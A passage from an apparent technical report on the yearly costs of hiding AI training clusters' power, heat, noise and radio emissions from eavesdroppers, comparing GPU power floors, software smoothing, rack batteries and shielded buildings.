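Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks GPU activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when activity drops. Choukse and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5%. Firefly can raise power draw to 100% of TDP, so it could close the gap that the hardware floor leaves. However, the checks use many CPU cores, and the dummy work shares part of its software environment with the training job, so a fault in one can crash the other.

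The slowdown comes mainly from the end of each dip, when training resumes and the dummy work has to stop. The GPU's activity counters don't distinguish between programs, so Firefly has to pause its own work from time to time to check whether the training job has restarted.

Meta avoided this problem by leaving its dummy program on all the time. The program uses only data in the chip's registers, which are its smallest and fastest storage, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than usual, the training job must be using the same part of the chip, and the program stops using that part. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3%, with a load of up to 800 watts per GPU. In a trial on a cluster that filled a region, the program removed the visible pulses from the power draw.

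That trial is the best evidence that smoothing works at full scale, but its standard for success was grid safety. If the trial relied on Meta's routine rack readings, which are one-second averages, any faster ripple would not have shown up. Also, if 800 watts is the GPU's total draw during a dip, the GPU still drops 220 watts below its power limit.

Oracle sends the GPU a stream of tiny test programs and measures how long each takes. These finish quickly on an idle GPU and slowly on a busy one, so the smoother can react to a change in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle calls the slowdown minimal but gives no figure. It says even a 5% slowdown could be too much on a run lasting hundreds of days, which suggests that its own slowdown is smaller. Oracle's example uses a synthetic workload.

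A reaction time of 5 milliseconds leaves a short notch in the power draw at each edge of a dip. The power supplies would mostly hide the notches from the site's meter, but a receiver beside the machine might still pick them up. Oracle also points out that its signal measures activity rather than watts, and a GPU can draw quite different amounts of power when running two programs that keep it equally busy.

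For security, the larger weakness is that the smoother runs as software on the machine it is supposed to protect. Meta's engineers can turn theirs on with a single environment variable, and malicious software in control of the job could set that variable just as easily. Firmware that the operator controls from outside the host is much harder to tamper with.

The slowdown is another drawback of software. A 3% loss on the reference cluster equals switching off about 2,500 GPUs, so the hardware floor is the better choice for as long as its circuitry lasts. Software could take over after that, or fill the gap above 90%.

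### Batteries and capacitors

Energy storage can smooth the draw without burning anything. It charges while the GPUs draw little power and discharges while they draw a lot, so the grid supplies something close to the average. To flatten a step of length $T$ completely, the storage has to hold

$$E = d\,T\,(\bar{P} - P_{\text{low}}),$$

where $d$ is the share of the step spent in the dip, $\bar{P}$ the average power and $P_{\text{low}}$ the power during the dip. For a one-second step in the two-level example, with full power at 1,020 watts, that is about 92 joules per GPU.

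NVIDIA has built capacitors into the power shelves of its GB300 racks, with 65 joules of storage per GPU. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that the new shelf, tested in a GB200 rack, cut peak grid draw by 30% while a language model was training. NVIDIA plans to offer the shelf for GB200 systems too. The capacitors already fill about half the volume of each power supply.

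By the formula, 65 joules would cover 70% of what a one-second step needs, but the storage required grows with the length of the step. If each 19.3-second step in Golden and colleagues' largest job had one proportionally long dip, the capacitors would cover less than 4% of what the step needs. For longer events, NVIDIA instead uses a power cap that rises gradually when a job starts, and a burner that holds the draw steady when the job stops and then tapers it off.

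Batteries hold much more energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt power supply that combines a filter for fast changes in power with a lithium iron phosphate battery for slow ones. The battery responds automatically to changes in the current, so the smoothing needs no software. They tested the supply on a load that followed the same training trace as Choukse and colleagues' simulation. The draw from the grid never changed by more than 10% of rated power per second.

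In a test on an old machine with two Titan X GPUs, the battery system also used 19% less energy than a software burn. That figure is too high for a long run, because the software burn needed about 41 seconds of warm-up before training could start, which is a large part of a short test but negligible over weeks. If burning adds 10.5% to energy use, as in the simulation, avoiding it saves 9.5%, minus a small loss in the battery and its electronics.

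The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. Jensen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the parts for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's $3.7 million estimated price. The reference cluster has 2,300 racks of 36 GPUs, and each rack draws up to about 56 kilowatts, so the parts would cost roughly $45 million. At their assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, saving 7.7 megawatts would repay that in just under seven years, which is longer than a GPU typically stays in service. Production models should be cheaper, partly because the prototype's battery was deliberately oversized, but installation would cost extra.

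The case for storage is much stronger at a site short of power, because storage doesn't raise the average draw and so avoids the 4 to 6% loss of speed that a floor could cause there. The batteries should also outlast the GPUs. In an ageing model, they take about 60 years to lose a fifth of their capacity on the H100 trace, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent power swings.

As a security measure, storage has different strengths from a floor. The prototype's battery weakens a rhythm in proportion to its frequency, starting from a cutoff at

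$$f_b = \frac{\beta}{2\pi},$$

where $\beta$ is the fastest permitted change, as a fraction of rated power per second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.016 cycles per second. A rhythm of one cycle per second shrinks by a factor of 63, so a swing of 80% of TDP becomes 1.3%, far less than the 10% that a floor leaves. Dips that come every 22 seconds shrink only threefold. A stop of ten minutes passes through almost unchanged.

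The prototype's battery uses less than 1% of its capacity, so it could probably respond ten times more slowly without being any larger. That would reduce the 22-second dips by a factor of almost 30. But storage returns the energy it takes in, so over hours or days the site's power draw still follows how busy the GPUs are, which only a power floor or real work can hide.

Storage also doesn't steady the GPUs' heat, or the fans and pumps that respond to it. The current inside the rack still swings, and a nearby receiver could detect the resulting magnetic fields. An operator concerned only about the supply line may prefer batteries, but one also concerned about heat and sound needs the power floor. For the grid, Choukse and colleagues recommend using both, with storage smoothing the swings that repeat with each training step and the GPU's own controls handling starts and stops.

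(There are other designs. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply with an active filter built in, which would do a similar job to NVIDIA's shelf.)

### Do grid rules make smoothing free?

If a grid operator already requires a cluster to smooth its power, the cost of smoothing shouldn't, in principle, count as a cost of security. How much this reduces the cost of security depends on what the operator requires and how the cluster complies.

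Limits vary from place to place, but Choukse and colleagues describe three kinds that utilities set: how fast the load may rise or fall, how far it may move within a second or so, and how much it may oscillate at frequencies that could damage generators. They give 0.1 to 20 cycles per second as a typical band for the last kind, which includes the usual rhythm of training. Operators that stray too far from their planned load may have to pay penalties or reduce their use. Jensen and colleagues add that some proposed data centres have been rejected because of the risk of unstable loads.

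Much of the pressure in 2026 concerns a different problem, data centres suddenly disconnecting from the grid. In July, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect more than 3 gigawatts of load, the largest event of its kind on record. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, had already issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, after repeated losses of more than a gigawatt. Most of the disturbances that Mughees and colleagues list are also sudden disconnections. The remedy is to keep data centres connected through a fault, which does not flatten their power draw during training.

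Oscillations have also caused trouble. In a 2025 investigation, Dominion Energy, the utility in Northern Virginia, traced a persistent oscillation to a single data centre campus. But it ran at about 14.7 cycles per second, much faster than training steps typically repeat.

Even a strict limit on power swings can leave a clear signal. In their tests, Jensen and colleagues assume a maximum change of 10% of rated power per second and a tight limit on oscillations above 2 cycles per second. The oscillation limit doesn't apply to a swing at one cycle per second, and the rate limit allows that swing to reach about 3% of rated power from top to bottom, since a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ changes at a rate of up to $2\pi f A$. For the reference cluster's GPUs, 3% is about 2.7 megawatts.

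How a site complies with the grid operator's rules affects the extra power burned for security even more than the limit those rules set. Suppose the reference cluster is idle 5% of the time and its operator wants to hold a 90% floor throughout, which burns an extra 10.3 megawatts. If the grid operator's rules already require that floor during training, security adds only the 3 megawatts burned in idle time. If a 65% floor would satisfy the rules, security adds 5.6 megawatts. If the site complies with rack batteries, which burn almost nothing, security adds the whole 10.3 megawatts.

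Rack storage is likely to become more common now that NVIDIA includes it in its power shelves, and sites that rely on it have less reason to run a power floor to protect the grid. For a new cluster, it is therefore safer to assume that most of the energy a floor burns is used for security.

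## The yearly bill for a whole cluster

Lost speed and wasted electricity need a common unit before they can be compared or added. Electricity has a market price. Lost speed is harder to price because the operator has already paid for the cluster and gets no separate bill for a slower run. But making up the lost work requires buying or renting more computing time, so the cost of that time is a reasonable price for the lost speed.

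### The price of computing time

Most of the cost is hardware. Jensen and colleagues use an estimate of $3.7 million for a GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's standard design. The reference cluster has the equivalent of 1,153 racks, worth $4.27 billion. If the operator writes that off evenly over five years, the hardware costs $853 million a year, and losing 1% of the cluster's speed wastes $8.5 million a year.

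Other price estimates for the GB200 are close. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the rack alone at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. A Tom's Hardware source puts the rack at $2.8 to $3.4 million. At $3.9 million per rack, losing 1% of speed costs $9.0 million a year.

Prices for newer racks are higher and less certain. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million for a GB300 rack, while the site's own source quotes $6 to $6.5 million. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on purchase orders from August 2026, puts the hardware at about $5 million. Morgan Stanley expects a next-generation Vera Rubin rack to cost $7.8 million, two and a half times as much as a GB200 rack. Losing 1% of its speed will therefore waste two and a half times as much money, though the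 rack will also do more work.

The yearly cost depends as much on the write-off period as on the price. Large cloud companies used to write servers off over three or four years and now take five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry accuses the industry of using long periods to inflate its profits. Cooper is not persuaded, partly because companies replace the same equipment on different schedules. At $3.9 million per system, a three-year period raises the cost of 1% to $15.0 million a year, and a six-year period lowers it to $7.5 million.

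Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies kept older NVIDIA chips in service for seven to nine years, but that a GPU earns most of its money early. If its value falls by 5/15 of the purchase price in the first year, 4/15 in the second, and so on down to 1/15 in the fifth, losing 1% of speed costs $15.0 million in the first year and $3.0 million in the fifth. The largest training runs tend to get the newest chips, so an even five-year write-off probably understates the cost of lost speed in those runs.

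Hardware is also only part of the cost of an hour of computing. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis includes electricity, the data centre and the cost of capital in its estimates, and its *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives $1.86 per GPU-hour for a large cloud company that owns its machines. At that rate, the reference cluster's 83,000 × 8,760 = 727 million GPU-hours a year cost $1.35 billion, so losing 1% of speed costs $13.5 million a year, about 60% more than the first estimate.

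The $1.86 looks plausible. Hardware at $3.9 million a rack, spread over five years, accounts for $1.24, and electricity for about 18 cents. Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley assumes infrastructure costs of $660 million for a 100-megawatt data centre, spread over ten years, which adds about 14 cents. The remaining 30 cents would have to cover financing and maintenance.

### How much electricity 1% of speed is worth

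US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At that price, drawing one megawatt all year costs $844,000. Cooling and electrical losses add to the bill. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that at peak a large cloud company's site draws about 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. At that ratio, each megawatt the GPUs draw costs about $1 million a year.

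The 7.7 megawatts that a 90% floor burns during training therefore cost $7.8 million a year. (A simpler estimate, 10.5% of an average draw of 0.9 kilowatts per GPU at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, gives $6.9 million without the cooling.)

To compare speed with electricity directly, let $h$ be the cost of a GPU-hour, $p$ the price of a kilowatt-hour, $u$ the ratio of site power to computing power, and $\bar{P}$ the GPU's average draw in kilowatts. Losing 1% of speed costs as much as wasting a share $w$ of the GPUs' electricity, where

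$$w = \frac{0.01\,h}{u\,p\,\bar{P}} = \frac{0.01 \times 1.86}{1.2 \times 0.0964 \times 0.914} \approx 0.18.$$

Using the first estimate of $8.5 million, with power at 10 cents and cooling left out, 1% of speed is worth 13% of the GPUs' electricity cost. With the fuller costs, it is worth nearly 20%.

Rented hardware shifts the balance much further. SemiAnalysis gives a retail rate of $4.00 per GPU-hour, but market rents in late 2026 were far higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, from the same generation as the GB200, at $9.52 on November 28. Such prices may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for the same generation of chips from $15.50 to about $11.

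The table applies the formula to a range of assumptions. Power costs 9.64 cents unless the row gives another price.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost of losing 1% of speed | Waste of equal cost, as a share of GPU electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, written off over six years | $7.5 million | 10% |
| Hardware only, written off over three years | $15.0 million | 20% |
| Full cost of ownership | $13.5 million | 18% |
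| Full cost, power at 14.47 cents | $14.2 million | 12% |
| Full cost, power at 29.02 cents | $16.2 million | 7% |
| Rented at $4.00 an hour | $29 million | 38% |
| Rented at $9.52 an hour | $69 million | 90% |
| Full cost, plus $10 million for each day of delay | $50 million | 65% |

The two higher electricity prices are the average for US commercial customers and the average for all customers in California, the most expensive of the contiguous states. Few operators would put a large training cluster where power costs 29 cents per kilowatt-hour. More expensive power also raises the cost of a GPU-hour, so the second column rises as the third falls.

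In the last row, a 1% loss over a year of continuous training is 3.65 days of work. The cluster's time costs $3.7 million a day. If finishing a day earlier is worth more than that to a company racing its competitors, the delay costs it more than the wasted computing. The $10 million is only an illustration.

Speed costs more than electricity in every row, though the ratio varies by more than a factor of ten. At the November rent, a setting that slowed training by 1% would cost nearly as much as one that doubled the GPUs' electricity use. The hourly price in a rental contract usually covers electricity, so the tenant pays for lost speed while the owner pays for a power floor, and they may well disagree about which setting to use.

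### When the site has no more power

The cost of extra power so far includes only the electricity bill. An operator who can expand the site also has to pay for the added capacity, but on Morgan Stanley's assumption that adds only $0.66 million a year per megawatt. Many operators can't expand, though. Ardestani and colleagues say that power supply limits AI data centres more than chip supply does.

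On a site with no spare power, any extra power used elsewhere leaves less for the GPUs. The reference cluster's power budget is 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so one megawatt supports about 550 GPUs. Their time costs $9.0 million a year, more than ten times the price of the electricity. The operator of a new site can avoid buying GPUs that the site can't power, and then loses only the difference between what their time is worth and what it costs. If GPU time is worth the retail rate of $4.00 an hour, the loss is still about $10 million a year per megawatt.

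Faster fans raise each server's peak power draw. At a site that plans capacity by measured draw, the extra 650 watts per air-cooled H100 server would leave room for 7.6% fewer servers. Patel and Nishball put an H100 server at $250,000 with networking and storage, or $50,000 a year over five years, so the lost capacity is worth $3,800 a year per server. The extra electricity costs about $550 a year. The reference cluster doesn't lose this capacity because its power plan already allows for the cooling units' full draw.

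A power floor doesn't raise the peak, so a site that reserves enough power for every GPU to run continuously at its limit doesn't have to give up any GPUs. Meta's plan reserves somewhat less than that. In the two-level example of a training step, raising the power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts added 54 watts to each GPU's average draw, and a 90% floor adds another 93. Together, these 147 watts exceed the average margin of about 100 watts by about 47.

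Covering that shortage would mean lowering the power limit by about 48 watts. Since 60 watts accounted for 2 to 3% of performance, this would slow training by roughly 2%, which would cost $27 million a year. On this cluster, the floor could cost more than three times as much in lost speed as in electricity. A site with no margin would lose the 4 to 6% estimated earlier.

Running GPUs at lower clocks frees power for more of them. Meta projected that cutting the power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would let the site hold enough extra GPUs to raise its total output by 9%, even though each one would be slower. At 900 watts, the projected gain was 6%. Total output differs by only a few percent between 1,000 and 900 watts, so the operator of a new site could fix the clocks somewhat lower and recover most of the lost work by installing more GPUs. The extra GPUs cost money, so this saves scarce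 power rather than dollars.

The reference cluster can't easily do this. Its power plan had room for about 86,000 GPUs at 960 watts, but other constraints, including the number of ports on the network switches, limited it to around 83,000. It can use the freed power for the power floor instead.

### The three settings together

This is the main reason the total cost isn't simply the sum of the three costs. Suppose pinned clocks reduce each GPU's full-load draw from 1,020 watts to 960 and slow training by 3%. With a floor at 90% of the new peak, the GPU draws about 948 watts on average during training. That is 88 watts above the original plan and within the average margin of 100 watts, so the extra 2% slowdown is no longer necessary.

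The lower floor also wastes slightly less power. The waste falls from 7.7 to 7.1 megawatts during training and from 59 to 55 megawatts during idle time. The operator might prefer to keep the floor at its old level of 918 watts and let power vary only between 918 and 960 watts. The training waste would then stay at 7.7 megawatts, but the signal would be less than half as strong.

The combined estimate uses three cases:

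- **Low.** Pinning the clocks costs 1% of speed and lowers full-load draw to 1,000 watts. The training job has short, shallow dips, with power falling by 30% for a fifth of each step, and the cluster never stands idle. Fixed cooling fans add 0.5 megawatts.
- **Middle.** Pinning costs 3% and lowers the draw to 960 watts. The job has the deeper dips of the two-level example, the cluster is idle 5% of the time with the floor on, and the fans add 1.5 megawatts.
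- **High.** Pinning costs 6.5% and lowers the draw to about 865 watts. The dips are the same, the cluster is idle 20% of the time with the floor on, and the fans add 2.5 megawatts.

All three have a floor at 90% of the pinned peak and use the full cost of ownership and the industrial electricity price.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed lost to fixed clocks | $13.5 million | $40.6 million | $87.9 million |
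| Electricity saved by lower clocks | −$1.3 million | −$4.2 million | −$9.1 million |
| Electricity burned by the power floor | $3.4 million | $9.6 million | $14.7 million |
| Electricity for fixed fans | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.1 million |
| **Total** | **$16 million** | **$47 million** | **$96 million** |
| Share of the cluster's yearly cost | 1.2% | 3.5% | 7.1% |

Adding up the separate cost of each setting would give about $75 million for the middle case. This is too high, mostly because it includes a 2% slowdown that the lower clock makes unnecessary.

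Lost speed makes up at least 84% of the total in each case, so the clock speed that the GPUs can hold is the most useful thing to measure. In the middle case, each percentage point of speed an operator recovers, perhaps by replacing slow chips or giving them more power, is worth more than the power floor's entire electricity bill.

The middle case depends on an average margin, and about eight of the cluster's 60 main switchboards have less than that. Ardestani and colleagues write that moving racks of support servers elsewhere can free some power, but that moving GPU racks would require too much recabling. If the operator couldn't free enough power, the job would have to slow by another 2 to 4%, which would bring the bill close to the high case.

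The high case is somewhat pessimistic. To lose the full 6.5%, a job must overlap enough of its communication with computing, and that overlap would make its power dips shallower, leaving less for the floor to fill.

Prices change the total as much as the engineering does. The middle case costs $34 million counting only hardware, at $3.9 million a rack over five years. It costs $94 million if the lost time is worth $4.00 per GPU-hour, and $214 million at $9.52. Raising the electricity price by half, to the commercial rate, adds only about $5 million.

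### A site six times as large

Costs for GB200s apply better to Colossus 2 in Memphis than to the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which was built around Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 was the largest until then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its IT power at 946 megawatts and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. Company filings that Epoch AI cites describe about 110,000 GB200s and 330,000 GB300s.

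Scaling the middle case by power multiplies it by 6.3 and gives about $300 million a year. Scaling by the number of GPUs gives $250 million, and by capital cost about $310 million, if the reference cluster's racks and buildings cost $5.5 billion. The GPU-based figure is probably too low because most of the chips are the more expensive GB300s. Scaled by power, the low and high cases come to about $100 million and $600 million.

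The owner lets other companies use the site, so lost rent could far exceed these figures. If all 440,000 GPUs each rented for the $11 an hour that Parekh mentions, 3% of their time would be worth $1.3 billion a year. Long contracts may well pay less, and falling rents would reduce the total further. The electricity price is also uncertain, because the site has its own gas turbines.

Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so one synchronous job probably doesn't occupy the whole site. The operator can therefore reduce the loss by assigning the slowest GPUs to smaller jobs, each with its own fixed clock, and pinning the GPUs of the largest job at a higher clock.

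## What shielding costs and when it is cheaper

The firmware settings cost money every year that the cluster runs. Shielding is mostly a one-off expense, so it could be cheaper over a long enough period. But the two address different problems. A shield blocks radio emissions that the firmware settings hardly affect, and it does nothing about the slow power swings that a power floor can hide.

### How a shielded room works

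A shielded room is a closed metal box. When radio waves strike the metal, they create currents that reflect most of the energy and turn much of the rest into heat. Engineers measure this weakening, called attenuation, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts the signal's power tenfold, so 50 dB leaves a hundred-thousandth of it and 100 dB leaves a ten-billionth.

Signals that escape a shielded room usually get out through seams, doors, cables and vents rather than through the metal itself. Inside a conductor, a wave loses about 9 dB for each skin depth it travels, and MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres for an 800 MHz signal. One millimetre of steel is about 140 skin depths thick, so it would weaken that signal by more than 1,200 dB.

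Welding closes the seams. *Design and Specification Process*, a chapter of US Army Corps of Engineers guidance from 1990, states that bolted and riveted shields provide no more than 50 dB of shielding in practice and eventually cost more than welded ones because of maintenance. Doors need metal contacts all the way round the frame. These wear quickly, so the same guidance calls for doors that initially shield at least 10 dB better than the walls. Every power, telephone and control line passes through an electrical filter where it enters. Optical fibre needs no filter because glass carries no current.

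Vents are bundles of narrow metal tubes, usually in a honeycomb. Each tube is a waveguide, and a wave can't travel along it if the wavelength is too long for the tube's width. For a round tube of length $L$ and diameter $d$, the attenuation is about

$$A \approx 32\,\frac{L}{d}\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{f}{f_c}\right)^2}\ \text{dB},$$

where $f$ is the signal's frequency and $f_c$, the cutoff, is 17.6 GHz divided by the diameter in centimetres. The Corps guidance limits tubes to 1 centimetre across for protection up to 10 GHz, with a length of five diameters. At 10 GHz, that gives 132 dB, a comfortable margin over 100.

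Most published requirements fall at one of two levels, which the Corps guidance describes as low-level (50 dB) and high-level (100 dB) shielding. For fibre cable entries, the US Navy's NAVSEA requires 100 dB up to 1 GHz and 60 dB at 10 GHz, tested from 9 kHz to 18 GHz. The draft standard for AI security by Thiergart and colleagues would require any system that handles the protected models to sit in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification. According to MIRI, some enclosures built to that specification reach 100 dB from 100 MHz to 10 GHz. However, a rack full of GPUs needs more air, power and fibre than such enclosures usually have to let in.

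Much of the public material on shielding whole buildings is about protecting against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion rather than eavesdropping. The main US standard for pulse protection is the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998). The construction is similar for both, since a box that keeps radio energy out also keeps it in, but only pulse protection needs surge arresters. According to WBDG, an online library of government building specifications, the US Army replaced its older shielding specification in May 2026 with separate ones for radio-frequency and pulse shielding.

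### What a shield stops and what it lets through

Shielding works best against radio leaks. *Kraken* (2026) showed that radio emissions from a GPU can leak a language model's weights to a distant receiver, and it concludes that metal shielding would solve this without software changes. The attack was a proof of concept with limited practical use so far, but deliberate transmission is already much easier. MIRI cites BitJabber, a program that used ordinary memory chips as a transmitter to send 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete.

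Slow changes in power draw are the biggest gap. Grid current in the US alternates 60 times a second, and a training job that varies its draw once a second varies the strength of that current. If the variation is a fraction $a$ of the average, the current has the form

$$(1+a\cos 2\pi t)\cos(120\pi t) = \cos(120\pi t) + \frac{a}{2}\cos(118\pi t) + \frac{a}{2}\cos(122\pi t).$$

The training rhythm therefore appears at 59 and 61 cycles per second, and any filter that passes the 60-cycle supply will pass the rhythm too. Anyone with access to the substation can read it. Commercial filters also tend to pass signals up to several kilohertz. By MIRI's calculation, a cable with 10 kHz of unfiltered bandwidth could carry 10,000 bits per second even if the signal were no stronger than the noise. MIRI proposes masking signals in that band by adding random noise to the line. Thiergart and colleagues require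 dedicated power conditioning.

Slow magnetic fields pass through the walls themselves. In one of the building designs below, 1.9 millimetres of steel absorbs about 120 dB at 10 kHz. Absorption in decibels is proportional to the square root of frequency, so the same steel absorbs only 1.2 dB at 1 Hz. MIRI cites a covert channel that sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away, which is too slow to steal weights but fast enough to steal an encryption key.

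By the usual formula for a single solid wall, 3 millimetres of steel cuts a 500 Hz tone by about 34 dB, so a row of air-cooled servers at 114 dB would still reach about 80 dB outside. Thiergart and colleagues ask for walls in Sound Group 3 or 4, which cut speech by roughly 45 to 50 dB, but the vents also need baffles. Vibration can also travel along pipes and through the coolant, and MIRI suggests breaking that path by letting the water fall through the air inside a tank.

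Shielding cannot block the heat a building gives off, because nearly all the power it draws has to leave as warm air or water.

An attacker can also send radio waves into shielded equipment and measure the reflections. *ShieldBypass* (2026) tested this on shielded microcontrollers and small programmable processors. The reflections changed with the chip's activity, even though the shielding blocked the signals the chip gave off by itself. These targets were far simpler than a data hall, and a guard with a receiver can notice the attacker's transmissions.

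| Emanation | Shielded room with filters | Distance to the fence | Firmware settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions | Blocks nearly all | Weakens | Little effect |
| Slow magnetic fields | Little effect | Weakens strongly | Floor shrinks the variation |
| Fast signals on power lines | Blocks most | Little effect | Little effect |
| Slow changes in power draw | No effect | No effect | Floor hides most |
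| Fan noise | Muffles | Weakens | Fixed fans remove the variation |
| Heat | No effect | Weakens | Floor steadies it |

### Published prices

The most detailed public estimate is in IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), which priced a welded 100 dB shield for a military communications building 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high. At December 1979 prices, the shield would have cost $875,000 outside the walls of a new building or $910,000 inside them. The building without shielding would have cost about $475,000. Materials made up about a fifth of the inside shield's cost before overheads, and most of the rest was ironworkers' wages. The estimate excludes the filters.

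The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives planners a quick way to estimate the cost of secure rooms for intelligence work. It starts with the cost of an ordinary office, $252.40 per square foot in its example, and adds a multiple of that cost for each security feature. The construction multiple is 1.00 if the room needs shielding and 0.30 if it needs only soundproofing, so shielding adds 0.70 times the office cost, or $177 per square foot.

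Consumer prices are now about 4.4 times their level at the end of 1979 and 1.45 times their level in 2012. Construction costs have not moved exactly in step, but these factors are close enough for a rough comparison:

| Source and scope | Original price | Price in late 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Research Institute: welded shield, new building, no filters | $875,000–910,000 for 12,000 sq ft (1979) | $320–335 per sq ft of floor |
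| IIT Research Institute: welded shield, existing building, no filters | $1.46–1.84 million for 12,000 sq ft (1979) | $535–675 per sq ft of floor |
| USACE: shielding alone, secure office | $177 per sq ft (2012) | $256 per sq ft of floor |
| USACE: all security extras, large shielded site under high threat | $681 per sq ft (2012) | $990 per sq ft of floor |

The last row includes the cost of soundproofing and of guards to watch the builders. The Cipher Brief reports a similar figure from a specialist builder, whose rule of thumb is $1,000 per square foot for a 200-square-foot secure room, before testing and accreditation. A room that small has more wall per square foot of floor than a data hall, so shielding a data hall would cost less per square foot.

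Shielding can also be priced as a share of the building's cost. *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, a page on a vendor's site, quotes specialists who put protection against electromagnetic attack at 3 to 10% of the total when builders include it from the start, and at 10 to 30% or more as a retrofit. On Morgan Stanley's assumption of $660 million per 100 megawatts, the reference cluster's buildings cost about $1 billion, so shielding them during construction would cost $30 to $100 million. Vendors have a reason to quote low, and the page gives no attenuation for these percentages.

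Of these estimates, only MIRI's is for AI hardware. MIRI estimates that the parts for shielding a group of eight 72-GPU racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The reference cluster has as many GPUs as 144 such groups, so the shielding parts for it would cost $5 to $22 million. Its GPUs occupy about six times as many racks as they would in MIRI's setup, counting the cooling racks, but larger enclosures wouldn't raise the total much, because the steel for a millimetre-thick skin around one of MIRI's groups costs less than $450. The filters probably account for most of the cost, and MIRI's range is wide because manufacturers mostly build filters to order by hand.

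The price is low because MIRI has a looser target, which is to limit leaks to a few thousand bits per second. That limit would protect model weights well but would do little for encryption keys. Under Shannon's formula, holding a channel with 1 GHz of bandwidth to 1,000 bits per second means keeping the signal about 62 dB below the noise. A jammer inside the enclosure can supply much of that gap by raising the noise. The design also relies on sensors, guards and surprise inspections, which cost extra, and the prices assume manufacture for AI clusters worldwide.

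(Buying protected equipment would be much more expensive. In GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a congressional audit, the US Air Force estimated that protection against emanations added about 25% to the price of equipment. On the reference cluster's racks, that would be more than $1 billion.)

### A price for the reference cluster

Suppose each of the cluster's five buildings has one hall, 250 by 400 feet and 25 feet high. Each hall's floor, ceiling and walls total 232,500 square feet. The 1979 inside shield cost $26.45 per square foot of metal surface, or $116 today, so shielding all five halls would cost $135 million. USACE's figure, which is based on floor area, gives $128 million. The two totals are close partly by luck, since one estimate is for a bunker-like communications building and the other for offices.

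This estimate leaves out two large items, power-supply filters and ventilation. The filters might cost $22 million, using MIRI's highest figure. Ventilation matters because nearly all the heat leaves these buildings as warm air. If the air warms by 13 °C inside, a 30-megawatt building needs about 1,900 cubic metres of it per second. At an assumed 2.5 metres per second through the honeycomb, the intakes and exhausts together would need about 16,500 square feet of vents per building, half the area of its walls. At an assumed $500 per square foot, vents for all the buildings would add $41 million. With the filters, that brings the total to about $200 million. A liquid-cooled building with its own water loop could carry most of the heat out through pipes and avoid nearly all of the vent cost.

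Shields on this scale exist. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions* describes an 84,000-square-foot building with a welded steel floor and walls of steel-clad panels, and a military solicitation on BidNet Direct is for shield tests on a building of about 175,000 square feet. An AI cluster is unusual in how much power it uses. ETS-Lindgren's project had filters for 6.5 megawatts, and the reference cluster would need 23 times that capacity.

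Upkeep is cheap by comparison. IIT Research Institute budgeted $142,500 for 20 years of inspection, cleaning, tests and replacement parts, or 0.8% of the shield's price per year. More than three-quarters of that was for the doors. That may be too low for a data centre, where technicians come and go constantly and every new cable needs a proper entry point. Under the Corps guidance, every opening must be on an approved list.

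The one-off cost of shielding grows with the area of metal, the number and size of the openings, and the electrical load on the filters. The filter load rises directly with the number of GPUs, and so does the vent area in an air-cooled building. The area of metal depends only on the size of the hall, so packing more GPUs into the same hall still makes the shield cheaper per GPU, while the cost of lost speed per GPU stays about the same.

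### Retrofits and distance

IIT Research Institute estimates that shielding an existing building costs 1.6 to 2 times as much as shielding a new one, largely because the builders have to strip out and replace the wiring, ducts and pipes. For an AI cluster, the lost computing time would cost far more than the extra construction. A retrofit that removes the interior walls took about 24,000 hours of ironworkers' time on site. If the work scales with area, one of the reference cluster's halls would need about 163,000 hours, or 41 weeks for a crew of 100. The GPUs in one building cost $270 million a year, so leaving them idle for that long would waste more than $200 million, as much as it would cost to shield all five halls when new.

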